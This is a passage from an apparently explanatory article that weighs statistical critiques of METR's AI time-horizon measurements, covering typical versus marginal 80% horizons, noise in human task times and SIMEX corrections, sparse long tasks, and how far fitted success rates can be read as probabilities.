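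Moss distinguishes the typical 80% horizon from the marginal one. The typical horizon is the task length at which a system has an 80 percent chance of success on a task of average difficulty for that length. The marginal horizon is the length at which it succeeds in 80 percent of attempts on randomly chosen tasks of that length. The marginal horizon is shorter because hard tasks lower the average success rate more than easy ones raise it. Suppose a system has an 80 percent chance on the average task, and the log-odds of success vary between tasks with a standard deviation of 2. By the approximation for a normally distributed omitted variable, it succeeds at only about 70 percent of tasks overall. At 50 percent, the effects of hard and easy tasks cancel, so the two definitions agree.

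In Moss's model, the typical and marginal horizons are far apart at 80 percent reliability. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the typical horizon is 21 minutes and the marginal one is 0.8 minutes. METR's original figure was about 15 minutes. Moss took that figure to be roughly the typical horizon, and concluded that METR overstated what AI systems could do at 80 percent reliability by about a factor of ten.

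Kwa replied in the comments that METR's method is closer to the marginal definition, because the regression includes every attempt at every task of about a given length and doesn't estimate the average difficulty at that length. Barry agreed that when a model has no difficulty term, variation in difficulty makes the fitted slope shallower. Moss then withdrew the claim that METR's figure was the typical horizon, but still doubted that a logistic curve could give the marginal horizon without explicitly averaging over difficulty.

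Kwa and Barry have the better argument. As with any omitted cause, METR's regression estimates a curve averaged over the variation in difficulty. Moss's remaining doubt is correct in principle, because that average is not exactly logistic. Loess estimates marginal success directly, without assuming a logistic curve, so it can be used to check how much this matters. Barry's results imply an 80% horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 of about 67 minutes with loess, against about 70 minutes with METR's curve. This loess fit smooths heavily, since each point uses half of the data, but it gives no sign that METR's figure is ten times too high.

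It is less clear why Moss's marginal horizons are so short. For what was probably Claude Opus 4.5, Kwa put Moss's typical horizon at about 110 minutes, METR's at 42 and Moss's marginal horizon at 5. Barry's model also averages over difficulty, but its 80% horizons were about twice as long as METR's. Barry suspects the difference comes from tasks that no human had completed under timed conditions. The lengths of these tasks are guesses, and Moss's model treats errors in those guesses as variation in difficulty.

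### Errors in the human times

METR's regression treats each task's length as exact, although the length is an estimate. For most tasks, METR uses the geometric mean of the times of people who completed the task. For the 29 percent with no usable human time, it uses an expert's estimate. Barry estimates that 80 percent of individual human times are within a factor of about 3 of the true length, and 80 percent of expert estimates are within a factor of 4.

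An error that multiplied every task time by the same factor would not change the fitted probabilities. If every recorded time were twice the true one, the estimated horizon h would double, but the slope would stay the same. The same reasoning applies to conventions such as how to average task times. Kwa notes that using the arithmetic instead of the geometric mean would raise average task times by about 25 percent.

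Random errors are worse, because they flatten the curve. Very long recorded times are more often overestimates than underestimates, and very short ones are more often underestimates. Suppose the logarithms of the true lengths follow a normal distribution centered on 10 minutes, and errors account for a tenth of the variance in the logarithms of the recorded lengths. A task recorded at 30 hours then has an expected true length of about 18 hours. Success on such tasks makes a strong system look better than it is, and the flatter curve lowers its estimated 80% horizon.

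Barry tried to remove the effect with SIMEX (simulation and extrapolation). This method adds increasing amounts of artificial noise to the recorded times, refits the curve each time, and extrapolates the trend back to zero noise. The table gives the results for Claude Opus 4.6, with the unadjusted horizons calculated from Barry's percentages.

| Curve | 50% horizon | Adjusted for noise | 80% horizon | Adjusted for noise |
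|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, separate slopes (METR) | 12.0 hours | 7.6 hours | 70 minutes | 76 minutes |
| Logistic with a ceiling of 0.995 | 11.2 hours | 7.1 hours | 77 minutes | 85 minutes |
| Logistic, shared slope | 8.4 hours | 7.9 hours | 96 minutes | 90 minutes |
| Weibull | 11.2 hours | 6.8 hours | 68 minutes | 74 minutes |

The adjustment brings the 50% horizons much closer together, which suggests that part of the disagreement between the curves came from their different sensitivity to noise. But the extrapolation is very uncertain. Adding about as much noise as the data already contain left the 50% horizon unchanged in some simulated datasets and more than doubled it in others. Barry cannot rule out any reduction between 0 and 60 percent. Capping all task lengths at 8 hours, a cruder test, lowers the 50% horizons of recent systems by only 10 to 15 percent.

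In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in the human times through to the horizons, which widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14 percent. A systematic error as large as the differences between people would have a much larger effect, moving the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR left out failed human attempts because, according to Kwa, people often failed for irrelevant reasons. But when someone gives up after five hours, that is evidence that the task takes longer than five hours, and counting such evidence in the same analysis raises the horizons by 28 to 47 percent. Correcting for random noise, by contrast, tends to lower the longest horizons.

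### How many tasks support the curve

Barry thinks the choice of tasks matters more than any of these corrections. A misspecified curve depends on how many tasks there are of each length and kind, and there are few long ones. *How to game the METR plot* counts only 14 tasks between one and four hours in METR's original suite. If a system's true success rate on such tasks is 50 percent, the rate observed on 14 of them has a standard error of about 0.11, assuming six attempts each and the correlation of two-thirds. A calibration check on these tasks could not distinguish a true rate of 50 percent from one of 65 percent.

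When METR (2026) moved to the larger current suite in January, the new horizons for 14 systems generally stayed within the old confidence intervals. This is only partly reassuring because the intervals are wide. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Leaving out METR's public tasks, about 15 percent of the suite, lowers that system's 50% horizon by 40 percent, to about 7 hours. Most of the difference comes from five research tasks on which the system did unusually well.

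METR has since marked all horizons above 16 hours measured with this suite as unreliable. Its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), has a section on robustness checks and two appendices, one on difficulty estimation and human baselines and one on time horizon diagnostics. Those topics cover the main weaknesses the reanalyses found. For any new horizon, the most informative diagnostics would be the observed success rates by task length and the change in the horizon when the curve is allowed to bend.

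### Which readings survive

The evidence best supports reading a fitted value as an average success rate. If METR's curve gives a recent system 0.50 at a task length that the suite covers well, that system probably succeeds in roughly half of its attempts at METR's tasks of about that length. For systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, Nguyen and Fithian's curve estimates this average better.

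It is a mistake to read 0.50 as the chance of success on a particular task once anything else is known about that task. Most two-hour tasks that the GPT-5 agent fails once are ones it always fails. If it has an even chance on each task in the third with mixed results, a second attempt after a failure succeeds only about one time in six. If the chance of success were 0.50 on every task, three attempts would produce at least one success 88 percent of the time. With this mix of tasks, the figure is about 63 percent.

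The 80% horizon is usable as a rough figure, though the choice of curve alone makes it uncertain by about a factor of two. Fitted values near 1 are not usable as probabilities. Kwa estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks at each length, more than METR has in total, with well under 1% of them broken or wrongly scored.

Horizons can still rank AI systems when their values in minutes are doubtful. Nguyen and Fithian's more elaborate model estimates each system's ability without converting it to minutes. After rescaling, these abilities match the logarithms of METR's horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996). The horizons may therefore measure general ability on the suite better than they measure time. However, small differences between systems mean little, and Kwa advises against caring whether a system is 10 or 20 percent ahead of the previous best.

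These results do not automatically apply to other kinds of work. Kwa reports that horizons for visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter than for software. If the slope stayed at 0.6 and the horizon were 40 times shorter, a fitted value of 0.80 would correspond to a success rate of about 30 percent. A company that wants probabilities for its own tasks needs to record successes and failures on those tasks and recalibrate.
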